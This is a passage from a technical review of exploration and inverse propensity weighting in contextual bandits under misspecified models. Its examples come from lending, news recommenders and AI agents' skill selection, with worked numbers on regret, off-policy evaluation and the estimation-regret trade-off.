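In *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems*, Chien, Roberts and Ustun (2023) tested whether a small amount of exploration can stop a lender's model from always refusing a group. They simulated a population in which the group made up 15% of applicants, and deleted every good outcome for the group from the first training set, so the first model refused all of its members. The lender then retrained a logistic regression over 12 periods. Each period brought 100 new applicants, and refused applicants could apply again. In one version, the lender also accepted a random 1% of the people its model refused.

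In the main setup, the final model's AUC on a representative sample was 0.671 without random acceptances and 0.738 with them. A lender that started with unbiased data reached 0.777, so random acceptances closed about 63% of the gap. In six similar setups, they closed between 52% and 65%. In an eighth, more complicated setup, they raised the AUC from 0.572 to 0.986. The lender with unbiased data reached only 0.678 there, so something other than filling in missing records must explain the result.

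When Chien and colleagues measured the AUC on the lender's own training records instead, it was 0.795 without exploration and 0.783 with it. A lender using this measure would miss the improvement and conclude that random acceptances had made its model slightly worse.

The main setup favours ε-greedy because the model has the same features and linear form as the true pattern. To correct its mistake about the group, the model mainly needs to change one coefficient, and a few repayments can start to do that. The remaining gap probably comes from the biased early records, which stay in the training set, and from the small number of random loans. With a misspecified model, as in the two-action example, part of the gap would remain however long the lender continued.

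Random acceptance is slower to correct a model's predictions for small groups. Chien and colleagues consider a group that makes up 1% of refused applicants, with a lender that accepts 1% of refusals at random. One refusal in 10,000 would then yield a record from the group. At 100 refusals per period, the lender would wait 100 periods on average for the first record, and one record would not be enough to change the model. They also tried favouring applicants with the lowest predicted chance of repaying when making the random acceptances. This raised the AUC in the main setup only slightly, to 0.744. It helped because deleting records had left the group with very low scores, and Chien and colleagues note that uniform acceptance would work better for a group near the cut-off.

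In a more recent simulation, exploration made little difference. *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (Lee, Padh and colleagues, 2026) compared five lending methods over ten quarters, all based on logistic regression. Two of the methods were identical except that one also granted loans to randomly selected applicants in an uncertain region between clear acceptance and clear refusal. Their profits and results on several measures of fairness were very similar. Two methods that explored more selectively also gave similar results. The only method that stood out changed the training objective to include estimated results for refused applicants.

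Several features of the design may explain the small effect. The lender had complete outcomes for the first quarter, so its initial data were balanced, with no group missing. It did not explore among clear refusals, where a model's mistakes are most likely to go uncorrected. Some of the simulations also distorted the recorded outcomes, a problem that extra loans can't correct. The study is therefore stronger evidence that exploration adds little when the initial data are good than that it fails when they are bad.

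Exploration can also take a long time to improve results. Lee and colleagues observe that in the experiments by Kilbertus and colleagues, the exploring policies did not overtake the deterministic one until the fiftieth round. If each round lasted a quarter, a lender would wait more than twelve years.

### Exploration in recommenders and AI agents

Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis (2020) studied the same question with real clicks in *Using Exploration to Alleviate Closed Loop Effects in Recommender Systems*. Yahoo had shown randomly chosen news articles to visitors to its front page and recorded whether they clicked. The researchers replayed these records one at a time and had a recommender pick an article for each visit. If it picked the article Yahoo had shown, they kept the record and used it to update the recommender. Otherwise they discarded the record. The remaining records were roughly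 the log that the recommender would have collected if Yahoo had used it.

They then trained new recommenders on 80% of such a log and tested them on the rest. The score, called nDCG, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the articles that users clicked appear nearer the top of the recommended list. The table gives the average scores of two standard methods, BPR and WARP, over ten repetitions. In the version with exploration, the deployed recommender chose articles at random with probabilities that increased with their predicted relevance.

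| Recommender that collected the log | Exploration | Score of new BPR model | Score of new WARP model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice (first set of runs) | not applicable | 0.222 | 0.240 |
| Random choice (second set of runs) | not applicable | 0.212 | 0.228 |
| BPR | no | 0.852 | 0.839 |
| BPR | yes | 0.796 | 0.797 |
| WARP | no | 0.804 | 0.802 |
| WARP | yes | 0.583 | 0.584 |

New models score more than three times as high on logs from a deployed recommender without exploration as on logs from random choice. A likely reason is that the deployed recommender showed fewer articles, which makes the clicked ones easier to predict. Exploration spread the records over more articles and lowered the scores, but they stayed far above those from random choice. Coverage without balance would be expected to produce this pattern, because the deployed recommender still most often showed the articles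 it ranked highest.

Jadidinejad and colleagues also argue that the deployed recommender can change which new model looks best. Their evidence for this is weaker, because the differences between BPR and WARP are small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. They also test each new model on the same kind of log it was trained on, so the experiment shows that exploration makes evaluation less misleading, but doesn't measure how much it improves the recommendations users receive.

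AI agents face a similar choice when they decide whether to run a skill, a packaged procedure for a certain kind of task. If an agent skips the skill, nobody learns whether it would have helped. In a simulation, *From Relevance to Execution Utility* (2026) overrode decisions to skip with probability ε and revealed the outcomes. The average AUC of the model predicting these outcomes increased as ε rose from 0 to 1, though results varied too much between runs to distinguish neighbouring values of ε. The increase is consistent with missing outcomes having limited the model, but a higher ε provides both more records and more balanced ones, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

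### When ε-greedy succeeds despite a bad model

A model can predict rewards badly and still rank the actions correctly. Banerjee and Gopalan (2024) use this fact in *Bad Values but Good Behavior* to identify problems in which ε-greedy finds the best actions no matter how wrong the model is.

Their simplest example has two actions and no context. Action 1 has a reward of 20 and action 2 a reward of 3. The model has one parameter, θ, and predicts 3θ for action 1 and θ for action 2, so it can't match both rewards. Fitting only action 1's records would give θ = 20/3, or about 6.7, and fitting only action 2's would give θ = 3. Least squares on any mixture gives a value between the two. Since θ is positive, 3θ is larger than θ, so the greedy policy always chooses action 1, the better action.

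The model's error can be much larger than the difference between the actions' rewards. If action 2 has a reward of 18 instead of 3, the rewards differ by only 2, but the best choice of θ still leaves an error of 8.5. Every mixture of records then gives a θ between 6.7 and 18, so the greedy policy still chooses action 1. The condition from Zhang and colleagues described earlier would not cover this case, because it requires the error to be small compared with the gap between actions.

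Banerjee and Gopalan call the set of such problems the robust observation region. A problem belongs to it if the fitted model ranks the best action first in every context, whatever the proportions of contexts and actions in the log. For a linear model with d coefficients, one can test this by taking each set of d context–action pairs that determines all the coefficients, fitting the model exactly to the true rewards of those pairs, and checking whether it ranks the best action first in every context. This covers every possible log because a least-squares fit to any log is a weighted average of these exact fits, so if they all rank the best action first, the average does too.

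For problems inside this region, Banerjee and Gopalan prove that ε-greedy has total regret of order √T after T cases when it explores with probability 1/√t in case t. The average regret per case therefore shrinks to zero, even though the algorithm makes only about 200 random decisions in the first 10,000 cases. The theorem assumes finitely many contexts, each with a positive probability, and its proof relies on the problem lying strictly inside the region, so that small sampling errors don't change the ranking.

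The two-action example fails this check. A line has two coefficients, so two records of action 1 from different contexts determine it. If both contexts are above 0.5, both rewards are 1 and the fitted line predicts 1 everywhere. Action 1 then ranks first even below 0.5, where action 2 is better. The check also fails with only three contexts, two above 0.5 and one below, so the continuous range of contexts is not the cause. The ranking in this example depends on the proportions in the log, so the example is outside the robust region.

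Changing only action 2 can move a similar example into the region. Suppose x can only be 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.9, action 1 has the same rewards as before, and action 2 always has a reward of −2. Action 1 is then best in every context. A line still can't represent action 1's rewards, but the lowest prediction from a line through any two of its records is −1.5. This occurs at x = 0.1, on the line through the rewards at 0.4 and 0.6. Since −1.5 is still above −2, every possible fit ranks action 1 first.

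Lending is more like the original example, because the lender wants to grant some loans and refuse others, and a modest change in the mix of records can reverse the decision for applicants close to break-even. A lender also can't confirm from its model's predictions alone that its problem is in the robust region, because the check requires the true average profit in every context, including those where the lender has made almost no loans.

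## Correcting the imbalance by weighting

An ε-greedy log contains the evidence a lender needs, but in the wrong proportions. The lender can correct those proportions when it fits the model because it knows each action's propensity, which is the probability that its policy would take that action. Inverse propensity weighting weights each record by one divided by its propensity. A loan that the policy had a 5% chance of granting then counts as 20 loans, and one it had a 95% chance of granting counts as about 1.05.

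### How the weights cancel the policy

With these weights, the squared error of a candidate model f on one record becomes

(f(x,a) − r)² / π(a|x).

In context x, the policy takes action a with probability π(a|x), and the resulting record counts 1/π(a|x) times. The product of the two is 1. If every action has a positive probability in every context, a long log therefore leads least squares to the f that minimises

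L(f) = E_x [ Σ_a (f(x,a) − f*(x,a))² ].

This is the earlier L_π without the factor π(a|x). The weights also multiply the noise, but by the same amount on average for every candidate. An analyst who had chosen actions uniformly at random would arrive at the same f.

Guo and Xu do this calculation one case at a time. They show that the policy still cancels out when it changes in response to earlier records, as long as each record stores the propensity that applied when the decision was made. A lender can therefore pool logs from several versions of its policy.

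In the two-action example, suppose the analyst logs 10,000 cases under the best policy with ε = 0.1. Action 1 has about 250 records below x = 0.5, each with a weight of 20, and about 4,750 above it, each with a weight of 1.05. Each group has a total weight of about 5,000, so least squares returns the coin-flip line, −0.25 + 1.5x, apart from sampling error. The next greedy policy therefore has its threshold close to 0.5, compared with 0.105 under the unweighted fit. Given enough data, the same correction works for any ε above zero. It fails at ε = 0 because action 1 then has no records below 0.5.

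With unlimited data, weighting also keeps the policy from alternating or drifting over repeated retraining. The weighted fit is the same whichever policy collected the log, as long as that policy had coverage, so retraining reaches its final policy in one step.

### What the weights cost in precision

The corrected fit relies heavily on a few records. If one of the 250 low-context trials happens to have an unusually high payoff, the fit counts that accident 20 times. Effective sample size measures the loss of precision. For records with weights w it is

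(Σw)² / Σw².

For action 1 in this log, the sum of the weights is 10,000 and the sum of their squares is about 105,000, so the effective sample size is about 950. The 5,000 records of action 1 therefore give an estimate of the average payoff only as precise as one from 950 equally weighted records.

Chen and colleagues derive a formula for the resulting uncertainty in a weighted linear fit under ε-greedy. The variance comes from noise in the outcomes and from the model's misfit, and both terms are divided by the propensity. Misfit adds variance because, when the line's error differs between contexts, the fit shifts depending on which contexts the few heavily weighted records happen to cover. The table applies the formula to the two-action example with 10,000 cases and noise with a standard deviation of 1. The error it lists for the threshold is an approximate standard error.

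| ε | Effective sample size for action 1 | Error in the weighted threshold | Average reward, weighted | Reward, unweighted, unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 198 | 0.068 | 0.723 | 0.500 |
| 0.1 | 950 | 0.031 | 0.738 | 0.553 |
| 0.2 | 1,800 | 0.023 | 0.741 | 0.657 |
| 0.4 | 3,200 | 0.017 | 0.743 | 0.711 |

Even at ε = 0.02, the weighted fit on 10,000 cases gives a much better policy than the unweighted fit on unlimited data, and the weighted errors shrink as the log grows. The weighted fit would do worse with only a few hundred cases, because the lower half would then contain only one or two trials of action 1.

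A common way to control the variance is clipping, which replaces any propensity below a floor with the floor itself. With a floor of 0.1, the 250 records in the example get a weight of 10 instead of 20, and the effective sample size rises from 950 to about 1,860. But the lower half of the range now has only half the total weight of the upper half, so even with unlimited data the threshold settles at 0.469 instead of 0.5.

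Whether clipping helps depends on the size of the log. With 1,000 cases, the unclipped threshold has a standard error of about 0.1, so a bias of 0.031 is probably worth accepting for steadier estimates. With 100,000 cases, the standard error falls to about 0.01, but the bias from clipping is still 0.031. A lender that sets a floor when its log is small should therefore lower the floor as the log grows.

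The same tension applies to exploration that fades over time. Chen and colleagues require ε to stay above a fixed positive level. Guo and Xu (2026) instead allow the smallest propensity in case t to fall like 1/t^α for any α below 1, provided that the propensities, once rescaled for this decline, settle into a stable pattern. But the estimates for rarely chosen actions then improve more slowly. With α = 1/2, halving their error takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times under a constant ε.

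Guo and Xu recommend a fixed minimum exploration probability for policies that depend on a possibly misspecified model. Algorithms usually explore less over time because they should eventually identify the best action. With a wrong model, a learner may never identify it, so stopping exploration has less benefit and still loses the data that exploration would provide.

### Balanced bandits

*Balanced Linear Contextual Bandits* builds the weights into two standard algorithms, linear Thompson sampling and LinUCB. Linear Thompson sampling draws a plausible set of coefficients at random for each action and takes the action that looks best under those draws. LinUCB favours uncertain actions and makes no random choices.

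The researchers estimate propensities differently for the two algorithms. For Thompson sampling, they approximate the true propensities by repeating the random draw many times and counting how often each action wins. LinUCB's true propensities are all 0 or 1, so they instead fit a logistic regression that predicts the chosen action from the context, and use its predicted probabilities. They clip the result in both cases.

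Their simulation combines a misspecified model with an unrepresentative first batch of data. The context is a pair of numbers, x₁ and x₂, each drawn from a standard normal distribution. There are three actions, with these average rewards:

- Action A gives 0.5(x₁ + 1)² + 0.5(x₂ + 1)².
- Action B always gives 1.
- Action C gives 2 minus the reward of action A.

The first 50 contexts all come from a small square around (−1, −1), and each is randomly assigned one of the three actions. In that square, action A gives almost 0 and action C almost 2, so the first model rates C highest everywhere. In the full population, A is the best action in about 65% of contexts and C in the rest. The algorithms then make decisions for 10,000 cases.

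One version of the model includes squared terms and can represent the rewards exactly, while the other has only linear terms. The table gives the share of runs in which each algorithm found the best assignment of actions to contexts. For the linear model, this means the best assignment that a linear model allows.

| Algorithm | Weighted | Correct model | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | no | 84% | 39% |
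| Thompson sampling | yes | 92% | 58% |
| LinUCB | no | 51% | 29% |
| LinUCB | yes | 79% | 30% |

With the linear model, weighting raised Thompson sampling's success rate by 19 percentage points and LinUCB's by only one. Thompson sampling occasionally tries action A outside the initial square, and weighting gives those few trials more influence on the model. LinUCB goes a long time without trying A because its estimate for A is low. Weighting by estimated propensities can rebalance the existing records, but it can't create records of A in contexts where LinUCB never took it.

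Weighting raised LinUCB's success rate from 51% to 79% even with a correct model, which should need no correction for imbalance in the long run. This is partly because weighting makes the estimates less certain, and both algorithms explore more when they are uncertain. Some of Thompson sampling's 19-point gain probably has the same cause. The weighted algorithms also had an extra setting to tune, the clipping floor, for which the researchers tried four values between 0.01 and 0.2. The simulation therefore shows that the weighted algorithm as a whole does better, but not how much of the improvement comes from a less biased fit. Even with weights, Thompson sampling failed to find the best linear assignment in 42% of runs.

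The researchers then turned 300 public classification datasets into bandit problems. Each example's features served as the context and the possible labels as the actions, and an algorithm saw only whether its chosen label was correct. Overall, weighting improved both Thompson sampling and LinUCB, but unweighted Thompson sampling still outperformed weighted LinUCB. Choosing actions at random seems to matter more than reweighting the data collected by a deterministic rule.

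Of these 300 datasets, 210 have at most 1,000 examples, and 243 have only two labels. The comparison therefore mainly covers the early phase of learning. The improvement is more impressive because weights add the most variance in that phase. The comparison provides less evidence about the late phase, when FALCON+'s regret rose again in the two-action example. The paper's theoretical guarantees don't cover the late phase, because they assume the linear model is correct. Under that assumption, the weighted algorithms have regret bounds similar to those of the unweighted ones.

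### Weighted least squares under ε-greedy

Chen and colleagues provide the missing theory for a simpler algorithm, ε-greedy with two actions and a linear model that may be wrong. They refit the model after every case using inverse propensity weights. As long as ε stays above some positive level, the fitted coefficients converge to those of the best linear approximation over the whole population. They also become normally distributed around those values, so the analyst can compute standard errors and confidence intervals in the usual way.

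In Chen and colleagues' simulations with curved true rewards and ε = 0.1, the weighted coefficients converged to the best linear approximation, but the ordinary least squares coefficients did not. When the true rewards were linear, both methods converged, and the resulting policies earned almost the same reward. The weighted estimates were less stable, and their standard errors took longer to become accurate, so Chen and colleagues prefer ordinary least squares when the model can be trusted.

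They also applied the weighted method to the Yahoo news records, limiting the choice to two articles. Readers clicked on 4.71% of the recommendations made by the weighted ε-greedy policy and on 4.14% of random ones. This shows that the policy learned something useful from real readers, but not whether the weights were responsible, because there was no comparison with an unweighted version of the same policy.

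Confidence intervals also require the policy to converge. Guo and Xu show this with a version of LinUCB that gives every action a probability of at least 1%. In their example, x is either −4 or 1 with equal probability. One action has an average reward of 1/2 and the other of 1/12, whatever x is. The model predicts each action's reward as a single coefficient times x, with no intercept. Over 2,500 runs of 10,000 cases each, the policy ended up in one of two states, depending on random events early in the run, and each state produced a mix of records that reinforced it.

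The weighted coefficients still converged to the right values in both states, because weighting cancels the policy's influence on average. But the policy continues to determine how much the estimates vary, so their precision depended on which state a run had entered. Across runs, the coefficients therefore did not follow a normal distribution, and standard confidence intervals would be unreliable.

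### What the weights cannot supply

The weights determine which approximation the analyst gets. The weights 1/π(a|x) give the best approximation for uniformly chosen actions. To get the best approximation for another policy μ, the analyst would use μ(a|x)/π(a|x). A poor choice of μ can bring back the original problem. In the two-action example, weighting the records to match the best policy would remove the low-context trials of action 1, and least squares would return the constant line at 1. Amortila and colleagues assume that the analyst does not know in advance which cases the model will face. Their disagreement-based regression, described earlier, does not require choosing μ.

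Weighting the data to match the uniform target does not ensure good decisions. Suppose the jump in the two-action example is at 0.9 instead of 0.5, so that action 1 gives a reward of 1 only in the top tenth of contexts. The best-fitting line over all contexts is then −0.17 + 0.54x. Its highest value is 0.37, which is below action 2's reward of 0.5, so the weighted analyst never takes action 1. The analyst's average reward is 0.5 per case, while the best policy's is 0.55.

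The line −4 + 5x crosses 0.5 at x = 0.9 and so leads to the best policy, but least squares does not select it because it predicts payoffs as low as −4 elsewhere. Unweighted fits can even do better by luck. If the analyst logs the best policy with ε = 0.6 and fits without weights, the threshold is 0.893 and the next policy earns 0.547. With ε = 0.2, the threshold is 0.7 and the policy earns only 0.45. The original example favoured weighting because the uniform line happened to cross 0.5 at the right place.

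Sometimes no weights can help. In Guo and Xu's example, the action that pays 1/2 is better in both contexts, x = 1 and x = −4. The model predicts each action's reward with a line through the origin, and if one such line is above another at x = 1, it must be below it at x = −4. So whatever the coefficients, a greedy policy that strictly prefers one action in each context takes the worse action in one of them. It earns about 0.29 per case instead of 0.5.

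A lender also needs accurate propensities. If its log records a 10% chance of approval where the real chance was 5%, the weights are half what they should be, just as they would be with the clipping floor of 0.1. Editors' overrides at MSN could cause such errors. Propensities estimated afterwards can replace missing ones only if the record contains everything that influenced the decision, as the ECG simulation showed.

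Coverage is even harder to replace. A lender with a strict cut-off has no loans below it to reweight, which limited what the method could do at Monedo. Even with coverage, weights may have little effect on a large neural network trained until it fits every record, as Byrd and Lipton found.

### Returning to an earlier policy

An analyst who can't find a good approximation can still avoid using a bad one. Krishnamurthy and colleagues do this with Safe-FALCON, a modification of FALCON+. It fits unweighted models and explores as FALCON+ does, but it also monitors the rewards it receives and returns to an earlier policy if they fall too far.

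At the end of each epoch, the algorithm calculates a cautious score for the policy it has just used. The score is the average reward in that epoch minus a margin for chance,

√( ln(m²/δ) / (2n) ),

where m is the number of the epoch, n is the number of cases in it and δ sets the permitted risk of error. For example, if epoch 12 has 4,096 cases, an average reward of 0.74 and δ = 0.01, the score is about 0.71. The scores need no outcome model, since each one comes from rewards that a policy actually earned.

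Within each epoch, the algorithm runs a test after 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on cases, and again at the end. It compares its total reward so far with the highest score from earlier epochs, allowing for the regret that FALCON+ would have under a correct model. If the total is too low, the model must be misspecified, apart from a small risk of a false alarm. The algorithm then returns permanently to the policy with the highest score, with the same randomization as in its original epoch.

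Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran Safe-FALCON 50 times on the two-action example, with an additional test on the average reward within the current epoch. The algorithm detected misspecification sometime after epoch 12, and regret did not rise again as it had under FALCON+. Each run then had constant regret because the algorithm had stopped learning. Stopping is a real disadvantage here, because weighted least squares would have approached the best policy. But with the jump at 0.9, weighted least squares would settle on a policy that always loses 0.05 per case, while Safe-FALCON could keep a better policy if it had found one.

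The guarantee for Safe-FALCON has two parts. One is the regret of FALCON+ under a correct model, which shrinks per case as data accumulate. The other is a permanent loss from misspecification, which over T cases is at most of order

√B × √K × T,

where √B is the average misspecification error defined earlier and K is the number of actions. (Many bandit papers write ε for this error, which has nothing to do with the ε in ε-greedy.)

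The bound describes how the loss scales rather than its likely size. The proof puts a constant of 20.3 in front of √(KB), so in the two-action example, where √B is 0.25, the bound allows a loss of more than 7 per case, although the best and worst average rewards differ by at most 1. With two actions, √B would have to be below about 0.03 for the bound to fall below that maximum difference. The simulation is better evidence that the method works in this example.

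A simple example shows why some permanent loss is unavoidable. Suppose each of two actions gives a reward of 1 in its own half of the contexts and 0 in the other half, and the model family predicts a single number for each action. Policies based on such a model must ignore the context, so their average reward is 0.5 per case, while the best policy's is 1. The lower bound of order √(KB) described earlier generalises this example to K actions.

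Foster and colleagues reach the same order of loss by running several copies of a bandit algorithm, each designed for a different level of misspecification. A master algorithm selects among the copies and favours those that earn more. Because a copy learns only from the cases in which the master selects it, they fit its model by weighted online regression, which updates the model after each case and multiplies the squared error by a weight. This weight corrects for how rarely the master selects the copy, whereas the weights in balanced bandits correct for how rarely the policy takes an action. The method also allows contexts to arrive in any order, which would suit a lender whose applicants change over time. Safe-FALCON assumes a fixed population, so a recession that lowered profits could trigger its test even if the model were correct.

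Neither method requires the level of misspecification to be known in advance. The algorithm in the 2020 paper by Krishnamurthy and colleagues did, and it bounded the loss per case at order K^(2/5) × (√B)^(4/5). With two actions and √B = 0.01, ignoring constants, that bound is 0.033, compared with 0.014 for the newer methods. The older algorithm's bound is weaker because it takes actions uniformly at random in a fixed share of cases.

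*Taming the Monster Every Context* (Qin and Zhang, 2026) extends these methods to problems with many actions. It generalises FALCON with an algorithm that chooses its exploration separately in each context. The algorithm looks for a mix of actions that has high predicted rewards and would also reveal which models in the family are wrong. If the family implies that two actions have closely related rewards, trying one provides information about the other, so the algorithm doesn't need to try both equally often. It refits the model only about log T times over T cases. The main guarantee assumes a correct model, with an extension to misspecified ones. A lender choosing among hundreds of combinations of loan size and interest rate could need much less exploration with this method, but only if the model family is roughly right about which loans are alike.

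### Searching for a policy without an outcome model

An analyst can also skip the outcome model and search a chosen set of policies, such as every possible cut-off on some score, for the one with the highest estimated reward. For each record, the action taken gets a value of r/π(a|x) and the other actions get 0. A policy's estimated total reward is the sum of the values of the actions it would have chosen, as in the proof by Kilbertus and colleagues.

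This method handles the example with the jump at 0.9. Suppose the current policy always takes action 2, apart from ε-greedy exploration with ε = 0.1. Out of 10,000 cases, about 50 will be trials of action 1 above x = 0.9, with an average payoff close to 1 and a standard error of about 0.14. That is enough to show that action 1 has a higher payoff there than action 2, whose payoff is 0.5. A search over cut-offs would therefore place the cut-off near 0.9. Least squares on the same records fits one line to all the trials of action 1, about nine in ten of which come from below 0.9.

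Foster and colleagues point out that the search is judged only against the policies in its set. A search over income cut-offs would do well by that standard even if income predicted repayment poorly.

Policy search also requires finding the best policy in a large set, a hard computational problem that Krishnamurthy and colleagues consider a serious limit on the method's use. Its estimates can be noisy too, because the weights multiply the rewards directly and no outcome model smooths them. On the 300 classification datasets, weighted Thompson sampling outperformed ILTCB, a leading policy-search algorithm. Most of those datasets were small, so the likely reason is that even a rough outcome model lets an algorithm apply what it learns in one context to others. Policy search should become more attractive as the log grows, because noise then matters less, while the error from a misspecified outcome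 model remains.

A lender could combine methods by fitting several outcome models with different weights or clipping floors, turning each into a policy, and choosing among the policies by their weighted rewards on a separate set of exploratory decisions. In the example with the jump at 0.9, this would favour the policy from the ε = 0.6 log over the one from the uniform fit, even though the ε = 0.6 line is the worse approximation over all contexts.

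## What exploration costs and what accuracy it buys

Before a lender adopts a new policy, it needs to know roughly what the policy would earn. Trying the policy for a quarter and counting the repayments would be expensive if the policy turned out to be bad. The lender can instead use off-policy evaluation, which estimates how well one policy would do from data logged under another. Where the two policies disagree, the log has relevant records only if the old policy explored, so the amount of exploration limits the accuracy of the estimate.

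### Three estimates of a policy's value

*Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) compares three estimates. In the formulas below, π is the policy that logged the n records, and μ(x) is the action the new policy would take in context x. The term 1[aᵢ = μ(xᵢ)] is 1 if the logged action matches the new policy's choice and 0 otherwise.

- The direct method averages the outcome model's own predictions: (1/n) Σᵢ f(xᵢ, μ(xᵢ)).
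- Inverse propensity weighting averages the weighted outcomes of the matching records: (1/n) Σᵢ 1[aᵢ = μ(xᵢ)] rᵢ / π(aᵢ|xᵢ).
- The doubly robust estimate starts from the predictions and adds the model's weighted errors on the matching records: (1/n) Σᵢ { f(xᵢ, μ(xᵢ)) + 1[aᵢ = μ(xᵢ)] (rᵢ − f(xᵢ, aᵢ)) / π(aᵢ|xᵢ) }.

Suppose the new policy would lend to an applicant whose predicted profit is 30, and the old policy had a 5% chance of lending to that applicant. If the old policy refused, the applicant adds 30 to the direct and doubly robust totals and nothing to the weighted total. If the old policy lent and the borrower repaid, for a profit of 100, the applicant adds 30 to the direct total, 100/0.05 = 2,000 to the weighted total, and 30 + (100 − 30)/0.05 = 1,430 to the doubly robust total.

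The direct method uses outcomes only through the fitted model, so it repeats any feedback bias in that model. In the two-action example, when the best policy with ε = 0.1 generates the log, the unweighted line for action 1 is about 0.42 + 0.73x. The greedy policy based on this line switches to action 1 at x = 0.105. The table gives the average of each estimate for this new policy and for the best policy. The standard errors are for 10,000 cases, noise with a standard deviation of 1, and a line fitted on a separate log.

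| | New policy (threshold 0.105) | Best policy (threshold 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| True reward per case | 0.553 | 0.750 |
| Direct method | 0.791 ± 0.002 | 0.734 ± 0.002 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.553 ± 0.030 | 0.750 ± 0.011 |
| Doubly robust | 0.553 ± 0.035 | 0.750 ± 0.011 |

The direct method ranks the new policy above the best one, although the new policy earns 0.197 less per case, and the tiny standard errors make this wrong ranking look certain. Any greedy policy takes the action with the highest prediction in every context, so no other policy can have a higher value under the same predictions. A lender that evaluated each new policy with the model it was built from would therefore never find a reason to reject one.

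Weighting and the doubly robust estimate both equal the true value on average here, even though the line is badly wrong, because the propensities are exact. The doubly robust estimate usually has the smaller standard error, since it weights only the model's errors instead of whole outcomes. In this example its standard error is slightly larger, because action 1's payoff is exactly 0 in the contexts with the largest weights, while the line predicts between 0.5 and 0.79 there. But the precision of plain weighting depends on where the payoff scale puts zero, which is arbitrary. If the analyst added 10 to every payoff, the standard error of plain weighting for the new policy would rise from 0.030 to about 0.28, while the doubly robust one would stay at 0.035.

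Dudík and colleagues also derive what happens when the propensities are wrong. Let e be the model's error for the new policy's action, f* that action's true expected reward, and d = 1 − π/π̂, where π is the real propensity and π̂ is the one the analyst uses. The direct method is off by the average of e, weighting is off by the average of f* × d, and the doubly robust estimate is off by the average of e × d. If the logged propensities are 10% but the real ones were 5%, d is 0.5, and a model that overrates loans by 20 makes the doubly robust estimate 10 too high. The estimate is called doubly robust because either an accurate model or accurate propensities would remove the error.

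"Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning" estimates a classifier's error rate on nine public classification datasets, using the result of one randomly chosen label per example. The direct method's typical error ranged from 0.063 to 0.281, and almost all of it was bias. Because the labels were chosen at random, this bias came from a poorly fitting linear model, not from feedback. A log from a greedy policy could add to the bias. The doubly robust estimate was more accurate than the direct method on all nine datasets and more accurate than weighting on seven. On the two smallest datasets, with 214 and 336 examples, weighting did worse than the direct method because its variance was so high.

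These formulas estimate the value of a fixed policy, but a lender that retrains every quarter may want to evaluate the whole procedure, including the retraining. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2015) extends the method to policies that change as they learn. The extended method uses the log to simulate a run of the changing policy, which introduces a small bias that the analyst can control.

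### The price of a given accuracy

Suppose a policy takes an inferior action with probability q in each of n decisions. Let Δ be the average reward lost each time, and σ² the variance of the action's outcomes around their average. The policy will try the action about nq times, so

cost of exploring = nqΔ,

variance of the estimated average ≈ σ²/(nq),

cost × variance ≈ Δσ².

The exploration rate q cancels out, so in this calculation the amount a lender chooses to spend determines the accuracy it gets. The figures below are for n = 10,000, Δ = 0.5 and σ = 1.

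| q | Trials of the inferior action | Cost | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 50 | 0.100 |
| 0.05 | 500 | 250 | 0.045 |
| 0.2 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.022 |
| 0.5 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 0.014 |

Halving the standard error from 0.045 to 0.022 quadruples the cost, from 250 to 1,000, because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trials.

At the loan prices used earlier, the lender loses an average of 40 on each applicant with an 80% chance of repaying, and individual results have a standard deviation of 280. To get a standard error of 20, just small enough to distinguish −40 from zero, the lender needs 196 loans, which cost 7,840. Applicants closer to break-even cost less per loan, but the lender needs more loans to classify them. If the average loss is only 10, the lender needs a standard error of 5, which takes about 2,600 loans and costs about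 26,000. A wrong decision about those applicants also matters less, so the lender may reasonably choose not to test them further.

The number of decisions also cancels out. A standard error of 0.045 costs 250 whether the lender decides 10,000 cases or a million, so a large lender pays much less per case. But this is the cost of estimating a single average. A lender that wants the same accuracy for each of 20 groups of applicants pays about 20 times as much.

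Later gains can quickly make up for the reward lost to exploration if the analyst uses the data well. In the two-action example, adding ε = 0.1 to the best policy reduces the total reward by exactly the 250 in the table. The average reward per case is about 0.738 after the weighted refit on that log, compared with 0.5 after a refit on a purely greedy log, so the weighted refit makes up the loss in about 1,050 cases. An unweighted refit raises the average to only 0.553 and takes about 4,700 cases.

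### A formal lower bound

A cleverer rule might escape this trade-off, for example by exploring heavily at first and then stopping. Simchi-Levi and Wang (2023), in *Multi-armed Bandit Experimental Design*, prove that no rule can do so in the worst case. Their theorem concerns n decisions between two actions without contexts. Let P stand for one possible problem, Δ_P for its true difference in average reward and R_P for the expected regret. Then for every policy and every estimate Δ̂ of the difference,

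max_P [ E|Δ̂ − Δ_P| × √R_P ] ≥ c,

where c is a positive constant that does not depend on n, and the maximum covers problems whose gap does not shrink as n grows. The simple calculation has the same form, since the standard error times the square root of the cost is σ√Δ.

The proof, in Simchi-Levi and Wang's online appendix, compares two problems that differ only in the inferior action's average reward, by a small amount 2φ. Telling them apart takes on the order of 1/φ² trials of that action. Each trial adds Δ to the regret, so a policy with regret R can make at most R/Δ of them. It therefore can't distinguish problems that differ by less than roughly √(Δ/R), and any estimate must be wrong by about that much in at least one of the two.

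The theorem is broader than the simple calculation because it covers policies that adapt to their results and any way of analysing the data, but it is weaker because it guarantees a large product only for some problem in the class. Apart from logarithmic factors, a design that keeps the product constant is Pareto optimal, meaning no other design improves its accuracy or its regret without worsening the other. Simchi-Levi and Wang provide such a design, with a parameter α between 0 and 1. Once the algorithm has identified the worse action, it keeps trying that action with a probability that falls like 1/t^α. Regret then grows like n^(1−α), and the error shrinks like n^(−(1−α)/2). With α = 1/2, a hundred times as many cases raise regret about tenfold and cut the error to about a third.

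Other researchers have found the same conflict in more complicated settings. Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Online Experimental Design With Estimation-Regret Trade-off Under Network Interference*, study experiments in which treating one person affects that person's neighbours, and *Adaptive Combinatorial Experimental Design* (2026) covers decisions that combine several actions at once. Zhang and Wang explain that the conflict arises because accurate estimates require the probability of choosing each action to stay safely above zero, while the algorithms with the lowest regret let that probability fall towards zero for inferior actions.

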